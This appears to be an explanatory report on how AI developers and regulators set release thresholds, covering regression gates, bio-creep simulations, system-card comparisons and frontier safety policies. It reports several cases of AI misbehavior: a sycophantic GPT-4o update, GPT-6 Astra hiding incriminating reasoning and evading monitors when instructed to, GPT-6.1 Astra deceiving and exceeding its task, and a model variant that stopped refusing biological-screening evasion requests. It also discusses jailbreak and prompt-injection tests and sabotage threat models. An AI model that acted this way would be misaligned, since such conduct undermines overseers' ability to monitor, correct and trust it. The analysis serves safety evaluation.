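| 5 | 3.5% | +0.5, passes | +2.5, blocked |
| 10 | 6.0% | +0.5, passes | +5.0, blocked |

Ten releases that each pass the test together raise the number of wrong facts from 10,000 a week to 60,000. In the last column, the team compares all later versions with one fixed earlier version, called the anchor, and this comparison stops the second step.

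The worst case is very unlikely if the gate uses a confidence bound to allow for sampling noise, because a version that is truly 0.5 points worse then has only about a 5% chance of passing, and ten would have to pass in a row. Smaller declines pass more often. With 8,000 conversations, a version that is 0.2 points worse would at first pass about 80% of the time, and ten such declines would triple the original failure rate to 3.0%.

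Many gates are less strict than this. Assay compares the measured drop with the maximum and leaves statistical tests for a later version. Under this rule, a version whose true drop equals the maximum passes about half the time. Assay's example settings also include an absolute floor of 0.80, which a score of 0.92 would reach after four drops of the permitted 0.03.

A gate anchored to the original version doesn't tighten when the system improves. If the team reduces wrong facts from 1.0% to 0.4%, the gate still permits 1.5%, so the next update could almost quadruple the failure rate and pass.

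### Bio-creep in simulated medical software

Medical researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep," a term from trials in which each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied whether it could also happen to medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had just proposed that companies could agree on a procedure for changes in advance, then update their software without further intervention. The proposal did not specify what would make a procedure safe.

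Their simulations used software that classifies patients as having a disease or not. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software detects, and specificity is the share without it whom the software correctly clears. An update counted as acceptable if neither measure was more than 0.05 worse than the comparison version's and at least one was better. Feng and colleagues compared six policies:

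| Policy | How it decides on updates |
|---|---|
| Blind | Approves every update |
| Fixed | Keeps the first version forever |
| Reset | Compares each update with the latest approved version |
| Baseline | Compares each update with the first version |
| BAC | Compares each update with all approved versions and limits the expected number of bad approvals |
| BABR | Works like BAC, but allows more errors after clear improvements |

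Reset and Baseline tested every update at the ordinary 5% significance level, however many updates there were. BAC (for "bad approval count") uses a form of alpha-investing, as Slice Finder does, but restores its error budget after a set time. In these simulations, it kept the expected number of bad approvals to at most 0.2 in any window of 15 periods. BABR also restores part of its budget whenever a new version proves clearly better than the last benchmark.

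The researchers ran each simulation 50 times. The table shows specificity, and the results for sensitivity followed the same pattern. The first column gives the value at the end, and the others give the average over the whole simulation:

| Policy | Gradual decline (final) | Rises and falls (average) | Growing training data (average) | Large improvements (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | – | 0.762 | 0.928 | 0.790 |
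| Fixed | 0.787 | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.682 |
| Reset | 0.719 | 0.790 | 0.879 | 0.770 |
| Baseline | 0.778 | 0.765 | 0.884 | 0.778 |
| BAC | 0.781 | 0.786 | 0.858 | 0.753 |
| BABR | 0.782 | 0.786 | 0.858 | 0.757 |

In the first simulation, every proposed update made one measure 0.025 worse and the other 0.0125 better, and the two measures took turns. Each update was acceptable when compared with the latest version, but every two steps left both measures 0.0125 lower. Under Reset, specificity fell from 0.787 to 0.719 and sensitivity from 0.788 to 0.715, so the total loss exceeded the margin on both. Baseline, BAC and BABR nearly stopped the decline. (The researchers left Blind out because it always ended up with a useless classifier.)

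The second simulation reversed the ranking of Reset and Baseline. The proposed versions improved for 15 periods, then alternately got worse for ten periods and better for ten. The first version soon became such a weak standard that Baseline approved almost anything. Baseline approved about 43 versions, while Reset approved about four, and it did hardly better than approving every update. At its worst, Baseline averaged 6.3 bad approvals in a single window, while BAC and BABR had none.

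Comparing a new version only with the previous one can miss a slow decline in quality, and comparing it only with the first version can miss a decline that follows an improvement. BAC and BABR did well in both cases because they check more than one earlier version. A team could get much of this protection by comparing each update with both the previous version and the best one so far.

The last two columns show what the extra caution costs. When the developer kept training the same model on more data, the averages for BAC and BABR were 0.07 below Blind's. When every proposal was 4 percentage points better than the approved version on both measures, BAC averaged 0.753, compared with 0.770 for Reset and 0.790 for Blind. All the policies except Fixed ended with almost the same specificity in each of these simulations, so the cost was mainly delay, with patients relying on a worse version for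 longer. (The paper's text gives a 4% difference between the final versions under BABR and Reset in the second case, but its table gives both as 0.802.)

The error controls also depend on stable conditions. In another simulation, conditions changed over time, so an update could look better at one time and worse at another. BAC ended with a specificity of 0.632, while keeping the first version would have given 0.772. Feng and colleagues concluded that BAC and BABR could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggested that experts might do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

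Simulations like these show how each rule behaves under chosen conditions, but not how often real software deteriorates. The rules may also work less well for AI teams than in the simulations, where the policies used new patient data in every period. If a team tests every version on the same 2,000 conversations, its developers may tune the assistant to them, even unintentionally. The team should keep some of the conversations hidden from developers and replace the rest regularly.

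### The FDA's change plans

Congress gave the FDA's idea a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A company can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to sell a device, and if the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without a new application. The FDA's final December 2024 guidance for AI devices recommends that the plan include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The company proposes its own acceptance criteria in the protocol, so how strict the tests are depends on the plan.

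Many medical devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are as safe and effective as a device already on sale. If that older device has changed under a plan, the law requires the comparison to use the version from before those changes. This prevents planned updates from gradually lowering the standard for other companies' devices. The standard could still decline along a chain of separately authorized devices, because each can become the comparison for the next.

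### Changes to the test itself

A difference between two failure rates reflects a difference between the versions only if everything else in the test stayed the same. Suppose the grader that recorded a 1.0% rate for wrong facts missed a third of the errors. A grader that missed none would record 1.5% for the same assistant, which would use up the entire margin even though the assistant had not changed. Conversely, a more lenient grader could hide a real regression.

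Changing the conversations has a similar effect, particularly if the team chooses them because the old version failed. In the paired results above, the old version gave wrong facts in 20 conversations, and the new version did so in 12 of those 20. A test of just those 20 would show the failure rate falling from 100% to 60%, even though the rate across all 2,000 conversations had risen.

*GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a comparison of this kind. One set of tests measures how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around their safety training. Attackers wrote these prompts to defeat earlier models, so OpenAI expected those models to do worse. Half the prompts for each test came from an attacker that had not generated any of Astra's training data. This checks whether Astra had merely learned to resist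 familiar attacks, but it still leaves the older models at a disadvantage.

An assistant's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, is also part of what users receive, so the release gate should test the combination of model and system prompt that they will get. If the team changes both together, a regression could come from either one, and the team can find the cause by changing one at a time.

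The solution in each case is to rerun the old version on the current test rather than rely on its old scores, even if nobody has knowingly changed anything. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with its latest ones because policies, graders and datasets change. It has also retired some tests that recent models pass almost every time. Less than three weeks after publishing Astra's system card, it corrected the model's results on HealthBench, a health benchmark, because it had set up the original test incorrectly.

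A model's name may not identify a fixed version. The Astra card's figures for earlier models, for example, may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI first released. Comparing Astra with the latest version of its predecessor is a reasonable way to judge whether users will notice a decline, but the predecessor can serve as a fixed baseline only if OpenAI also keeps its original version.

Assay relies on saved scores but attaches a fingerprint to them, a code calculated from the test settings and the versions of the scoring methods. If the fingerprint changes or a test has no saved score, the tool gives a warning, or fails the test in strict mode. The warnings are easy to overlook because the release can go ahead by default. The fingerprint also wouldn't change if an outside company updated a grading model without changing its name.

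If the old version no longer exists, the team can regrade any saved answers with the new grader, but it can't find out how the old version would have handled new conversations. A team that plans to use an anchor should therefore keep a working copy of it.

### The April 2025 sycophancy update

A working copy of the old version is also useful when release tests fail to stop a bad update. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

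The update had passed the comparisons that OpenAI ran. The standard test results generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It weighed the good results against the testers' impressions and released the update.

User preferences were a poor check on this failure because people sometimes prefer an assistant that agrees with them. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. So the user test was likely to reward some of the behavior that training had encouraged. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, which is another reason to test the final combination.

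By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

No release test measured sycophancy, so a stricter margin or an absolute limit would not have helped, but a rule about the testers' concerns could have. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative. Before then, it had mostly used its tests for hallucination and deception to track progress, not to block releases directly.

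OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It now publishes safety results for at least some smaller updates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for an October update to two models, has sections on hallucinations, mental health conversations and deceptive interactions with users.

### Comparisons in 2026 system cards

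Recent system cards use both kinds of threshold, but they mostly report everyday safety results relative to an earlier model. These examples come from the Astra card and two from Anthropic, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards:

| Model | Result | Compared with |
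|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Safe answers to difficult requests | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra | Protections for users under 18 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unnecessary refusals | GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity capability | A fixed "Critical" threshold |
| Claude Opus 5 | Risk from misaligned behavior | Claude Fable 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Everyday safety | Claude Mythos 5 |
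| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Biological risk | Fixed capability thresholds |

Both companies released newer models in November 2026, including the ones in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

OpenAI found that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on its tests of difficult requests. It also reported that resistance to one kind of prompt injection, in which malicious instructions are hidden in a web page or document to redirect the model, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That is an increase of less than four percentage points, but the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI built many of these tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the results don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

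OpenAI reported that one of Astra's regressions, in handling hateful requests that combined text and images, was not statistically significant. When a developer tests many categories, a few small declines are likely to occur by chance, so this one may well be harmless. Still, a non-significant difference doesn't establish that the new model is no worse. The assistant's increase in wrong facts wasn't significant either, yet the non-inferiority gate blocked the new version. A margin and a confidence interval would show how large a regression the test could have missed.

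OpenAI treated another decline, in how well Astra could be monitored, as real. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write before they answer. Astra had more control over this text than GPT-5.6 Sol did and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI disclosed this and released the model anyway. It pointed out that the evidence came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions overall. It also extended its monitoring for misaligned behavior to all external use of Astra with tools.

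That decision may have been right, but a rule of "no worse on any measure" would have blocked the release. Developers who let gains in one area offset declines in another need to decide beforehand which declines they will accept. Otherwise, almost any new model can pass, since it will usually be better at something.

Anthropic compares new models with earlier ones, and a model assessed this way can become the baseline for a later one. When it released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model's level of misaligned behavior was low and similar to Opus 4.8's. In July it argued that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties and was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. (The EU's code of practice allows a related argument for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.) In September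 it compared Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 and described the everyday safety results as mixed.

A chain like this has the same structure as the Reset policy in the bio-creep study. That doesn't mean Anthropic's models have become less safe, and its fixed capability thresholds provide a separate check on some risks. But readers can't combine "similar to" and "mixed compared with" to work out how Mythos 5.1 compares with Opus 4.8. A column with one older model's results on the current tests would answer that question. Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from very low to low with the 5.1 models, so the broad risk levels do show some change over time.

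The clearest case of a regression stopping a release came later in September, when OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone than previous models to deceive and to exceed what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. That sounds like a relative rule, but *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model didn't meet safety standards, which sounds like an absolute one. Both accounts could be true. A relative rule would let the next model through if it were no more deceptive than its predecessor, whereas an absolute rule might not.

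OpenAI handled a narrower regression in GPT-6.2 Astra without canceling the model. SecureBio, an outside group that assesses biological risks, received early access on October 26. It tested one variant without the separate programs that block dangerous biological requests, so only the model's own training could make it refuse. SecureBio reported in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that this variant rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading biological screening, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in that benchmark, and released the model on November 17.

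Variants with all safeguards switched on had refused those requests throughout. A release test that compared only the finished products would therefore have found no regression, even though the model's own refusals, one of the two layers of protection, had largely stopped working. SecureBio found the problem because it tested that layer separately and knew how earlier models had behaved under the same conditions.

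## Release rules for severe risks

A team can count a model's unsafe medical answers, but the worst harms, such as a biological attack or sabotage by an AI system, have too few past cases to estimate a rate. Setting a limit based on how much harm is tolerable would require the probability that a model's help leads to a catastrophe, which nobody knows. Developers therefore base release rules on what a model can do, or on how much it adds to existing risks.

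### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes an ability that should lead a developer to strengthen its protections or hold a model back. To write one, the developer works backwards from a harm:

1. Describe who might cause the harm and how, such as a small group making a known pathogen.
2. Work out what stops that group today, which is often a lack of expertise.
3. Describe what a model would have to do to remove that obstacle.
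4. Choose tests that would show whether a model can do it.
5. Decide which protections a model with that ability needs.

The result is an absolute threshold, because whether a model reaches it doesn't depend on what other models can do. It is also an imperfect stand-in for risk, because a very capable model behind strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anybody can download and modify.

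Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, has four such thresholds:

| Threshold | What reaches it |
|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | A model that significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | A model that replaces the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need |
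| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Systems with enough trust, access and ability that they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely |
| Automated research | Systems that fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI |

Two of these thresholds contain a baseline. In the threshold for new weapons, "otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. One of the two ways to reach the threshold for automated research is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic compares the pace with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and with the pace it would otherwise expect.

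Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two normal years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the threshold requires about that much in one year.

The choice of baseline matters here too. Suppose progress would have slowed from ninefold a year to threefold without AI tools, but the tools kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace, since two years of threefold progress multiply to ninefold, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic clarified in July that this wouldn't count toward the threshold. It reasoned that the slowdown from other causes might keep cancelling out the help from AI, and it wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway acceleration.

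Even a clearly worded threshold can be hard to apply. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risks. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

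### Marginal risk and its baselines

Researchers can estimate part of a model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to a stated baseline, with an uplift trial, which measures how much the model improves people's performance. Suppose the example assistant's team recruits volunteers with science degrees and divides them randomly into groups. Each group has different tools for a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a weapon. With the new version of the assistant, 30% of the volunteers succeed. The other groups do worse (all these figures are invented):

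| Baseline | Success rate | Uplift from the new version |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, only books and websites | 10% | 20 points |
| The best AI models of 2023 | 14% | 16 points |
| The assistant's previous version | 26% | 4 points |
| The best competing model | 28% | 2 points |

If the team allows an uplift of up to 5 points, the new version fails against the first two baselines and passes against the last two, even though the volunteers, task and model are the same in every case.

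Comparing the model with the baseline without AI shows how much help it gives in total. Comparing it with the 2023 baseline leaves out help that older models could also give. Neither baseline changes as new models come out, so a limit of 5 points above the 2023 result is always 19%. This limit is an absolute threshold in practice, even though the team expresses it as a difference. However, someone has to keep the 2023 models running, and volunteers used to newer AI may do worse without it than people did in 2023.

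Comparing the new assistant with its previous version shows what this release changes, but the permitted level rises with every release. Comparing it with the competing model shows what an attacker would gain by switching to the new assistant, but the permitted level then depends on other companies, including any with weak safeguards. The team would also need to test the competing model in the form the public gets, because a model that refuses dangerous requests gives attackers less help than its knowledge suggests.

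Many developers allow this last comparison. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, reviewed the safety frameworks of thirteen organizations in October 2025 and found that at least six referred to competitors' models. Jide Alaga and Michael Chen argue in *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (2025) that the baseline needs particular care when it includes existing AI. Each new model can look acceptable beside those already available while the total risk keeps rising.

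An uplift trial measures only part of the risk. To estimate the chance of catastrophe from the trial's success rate, the team would also need to know how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could complete the other steps, and how often someone would stop them.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) starts from absolute risk and allows some relative shortcuts. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, those that could pose risks to society as a whole.

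Measure 4.1 requires a developer to define measurable tiers for each major risk. The developer must define the tiers in terms of a model's capabilities, but may also use other criteria, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer must also explain why staying within its chosen tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and may not go ahead with the model until the risk is acceptable.

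The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment, tests that understate a model's abilities, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose the example team sets a tier at a 35% success rate in its laboratory trial. If its tests could understate the assistant's ability by 5 points and later improvements could add 3, the team should act at 27%. The new version, at 30%, would be below the tier but inside the margin.

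Under the Code, each developer proposes its own tiers and margin, so two companies could sign it and accept quite different levels of risk. The regulator can question their reasoning, but it has no common figure to hold them to.

Appendix 2 sets out when a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen. It must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must not know of any other change that would increase the risk. A model that qualifies gets lighter treatment, including an exemption from independent outside evaluation for that risk.

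For the example team, a cheaper variant that gave less uplift than the previous version might qualify, but the new version would not, because it gives 4 points more. This rule is much stricter than one that lets each release be slightly worse than the last. The developer must also know the reference model in detail, including its design and safeguards, which usually rules out a competitor's closed model.

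The weak point is that a model can become a reference without the Code's full risk assessment if it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The developer must still have no reasonable grounds to think the older model's risk is unacceptable, but it doesn't need evidence that the risk is acceptable. This exception matters more for smaller new models than for the most capable ones, which will usually outscore anything from before July 2025.

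Commitment 6, on security, uses a different baseline. It requires developers to protect their models from theft, but exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one they could download. As downloadable models improve, the exemption covers more capable models, whether or not the downloadable ones are safe.

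### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's policy has moved from a promise about absolute risk toward one that also considers other developers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version (September 2023) committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

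The details behind that promise changed several times. According to the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the October 2024 update dropped a requirement for a sixfold buffer in testing because the science wasn't good enough to determine the buffer's size. It also turned a threshold for models that could copy themselves and operate independently into a checkpoint for further testing. Anthropic had decided that the abilities it first had in mind didn't call for stronger safeguards.

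In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. In the same month, it activated the wider set of safeguards that included this standard. Anthropic said the relevant threats didn't depend much on insiders stealing a model. That may be right, but a limit offers less protection if the company can revise it as its models get close.

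Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, a complete rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company will do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. For the automated research threshold, for example, it recommends that developers make a strong case that even attackers backed by leading states couldn't use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, monitor its AI development closely, and publish reports on the results.

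Anthropic's main reason is a collective-action problem, in which each party acting alone can't achieve what all could achieve together. Version 3.4 sets out the argument as follows:

1. The total risk from AI depends on all the leading developers.
2. If one of them paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace.
3. The developer that paused would also lose some of its ability to do safety research and influence policy.
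4. So a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe.

In July 2026, Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. When it announced version 3.0, it also gave two practical reasons. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others to act, and some of the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

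The policy still requires some absolute judgments. Anthropic says it will publish a risk report every three to six months and assess the risk that each threat still poses after the company's safeguards. It must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk from all developers' AI.

Anthropic has stricter requirements for decisions that rest on marginal risk. If it finds that industry-wide risk is high and uses marginal risk to help justify going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, describe the benefits of going ahead, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a risk report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board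 and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve it too.

These approvals make the argument harder to use quietly, but they don't limit how much risk the company may accept. The policy also doesn't define how large a role counts as "major".

Anthropic also makes promises that depend on its competitors' behavior. They cover models that reach the automated research threshold:

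| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Delay as needed until it at least matches their overall protection |
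| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table doesn't cover a close race with a careless competitor. Anthropic hasn't promised to delay in that case, although the total risk might be highest then. It does say that it would strongly consider pausing in cases outside the table.

Critics see this as a retreat. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticizes the company for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't show that risks are under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility. Both descriptions are fair, because the new policy gives Anthropic more room to respond to what others do but leaves outsiders with fewer promises to hold it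 to.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open entirely new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also during development for a Critical model.

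These levels are absolute thresholds with a fixed baseline. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so the release of a stronger competing model doesn't change the comparison.

However, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, but this condition is relative, so it offers little assurance if the other developer has almost no safeguards.

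Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protections. For biological and similar weapons, the level depends on how much additional harm a model could enable by helping people with low to medium resources. One of the levels for AI research uses the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024 as a baseline and gives a doubling as an example of substantial acceleration. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protections might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

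OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use fixed capability thresholds to decide when a model needs closer attention. They differ more in what happens after a model reaches one. OpenAI describes when it might lower its safeguards, while Anthropic specifies who must approve a decision that relies on competitors' risks. Google DeepMind's warning was broader and came with fewer conditions.

### Whether small increases add up

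The main objection to a moving baseline is that small increases can add up, as in bio-creep, but here several companies move the baseline. Suppose every developer may release a model that raises the success rate in the laboratory trial by up to 2 percentage points over the best model available. If five developers each released two models a year, and each model added the full 2 points, the rate would rise from 28% to 48% in one year. A developer that counted only its own releases would see an increase of 4 points. A fixed limit on the success rate would prevent this accumulation.

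The increases don't always accumulate, though. An attacker who can choose among several models will probably use the most helpful one. If ten companies release models that each give attackers a 28% success rate, the tenth adds almost nothing for an attacker who already has access to the others. For this kind of misuse, the risk depends mostly on the best model available to attackers, so it accumulates only when new models are more helpful to them than the existing ones.

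Accident risks, however, add up across companies. If a model might sabotage its own developer's work, another company's equally risky model adds to the danger. Suppose each of five companies has an independent 1% chance a year of a catastrophe of this kind. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, even though each company could truthfully say that it was no riskier than the others. The argument that competitors' models can already do the same thing is therefore much stronger when the concern is help for attackers than when it is misaligned AI.

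Some increases can also be reversed, since a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, though it can't recall one that people have downloaded. Better defenses, such as faster vaccine production, can reduce the harm from a given level of ability. The objection is strongest when releases repeatedly raise the maximum, people can keep using the old models, and defenses improve slowly.

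One reply is that marginal risk is at least easier to measure. In a trial, many unknowns affect every group. If the laboratory task is easier than making a real weapon, for example, it is easier for volunteers with either model. The team doesn't need to know the yearly chance of an attack to see whether a new model gives more help than an old one.

That is a good reason to run such comparisons, but they aren't easy. With 100 volunteers in each group, the standard error of the difference between 30% and 28% is about 6.4 points, so the team couldn't distinguish a 2-point increase from no increase or a 10-point one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point increase, the team would need about 8,000 volunteers per group.

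### What one developer's restraint can achieve

The collective-action argument is harder to answer. If the example team held back its new version, attackers could still use the competing model, and their best success rate would fall only from 30% to 28%. The team would give up revenue and influence for a small reduction in risk.

But every company can use marginal risk to justify releasing a dangerous model. Suppose two companies offer equally dangerous models, either of which raises attackers' success rate from 10% to 30%. If one company withdraws its model, attackers use the other and the rate stays at 30%. As long as the other model stays available, each company can correctly claim that its own adds no marginal risk, even though the two together add 20 percentage points.

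Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This argument depends mainly on whether other companies' behavior is fixed. The risks from a competitor's model that anyone can already download may be unavoidable, but those from a model the competitor hasn't released aren't, because regulation, public pressure or another company's example might still change what the competitor does.

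Anthropic's history gives some reason to think that one company's example can influence others. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this influence a "Race to the Top" and says that job candidates have contributed by telling other companies which practices made them choose Anthropic. If restraint changes what competitors do, a calculation that holds their behavior constant will underestimate the value of restraint. Amodei also argues that a company has more influence when it is ahead, and accepts that staying ahead speeds up the whole field, so the hope of influencing competitors can also support moving faster.

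In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause doesn't cover development, and Amodei considers halting development both infeasible and undesirable. He also proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside evaluators and would limit the pace of the leading companies. Such a law would change companies' incentives, because a company that slowed down would know that its competitors had to as well.

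It is too early to tell whether other companies will follow. If they do, the pause will have reduced risk more than a comparison with their current models suggests.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's absolute judgments

If a judgment of marginal risk isn't enough to establish that the total risk is tolerable, someone has to judge the total directly. Anthropic tried to do this for misalignment in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, which concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. The report's eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. One supporting claim relies on experience with Anthropic's earlier models, so even this absolute judgment is partly a comparison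 with the past.

In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

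An invented calculation shows why the reason matters:

risk = chance of hidden harmful goals × chance the model can act on them unnoticed × chance safeguards fail

If those chances are 2%, 5% and 20%, the risk is 0.02%. If the next model is certain to be able to act unnoticed, the 5% becomes 100% and the risk rises twentyfold to 0.4%, even though the model's goals are no more likely to be harmful and the safeguards are just as good. A "low" rating that depends mainly on limited ability may therefore not hold for the next model.

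Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing their text.

METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict in May about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests, which was too late to inform a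 release decision.

Safeguards can also be weaker than a developer believes. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that help block dangerous requests. During those months, anyone who judged the risk from the company's description of its safeguards would have underestimated it.

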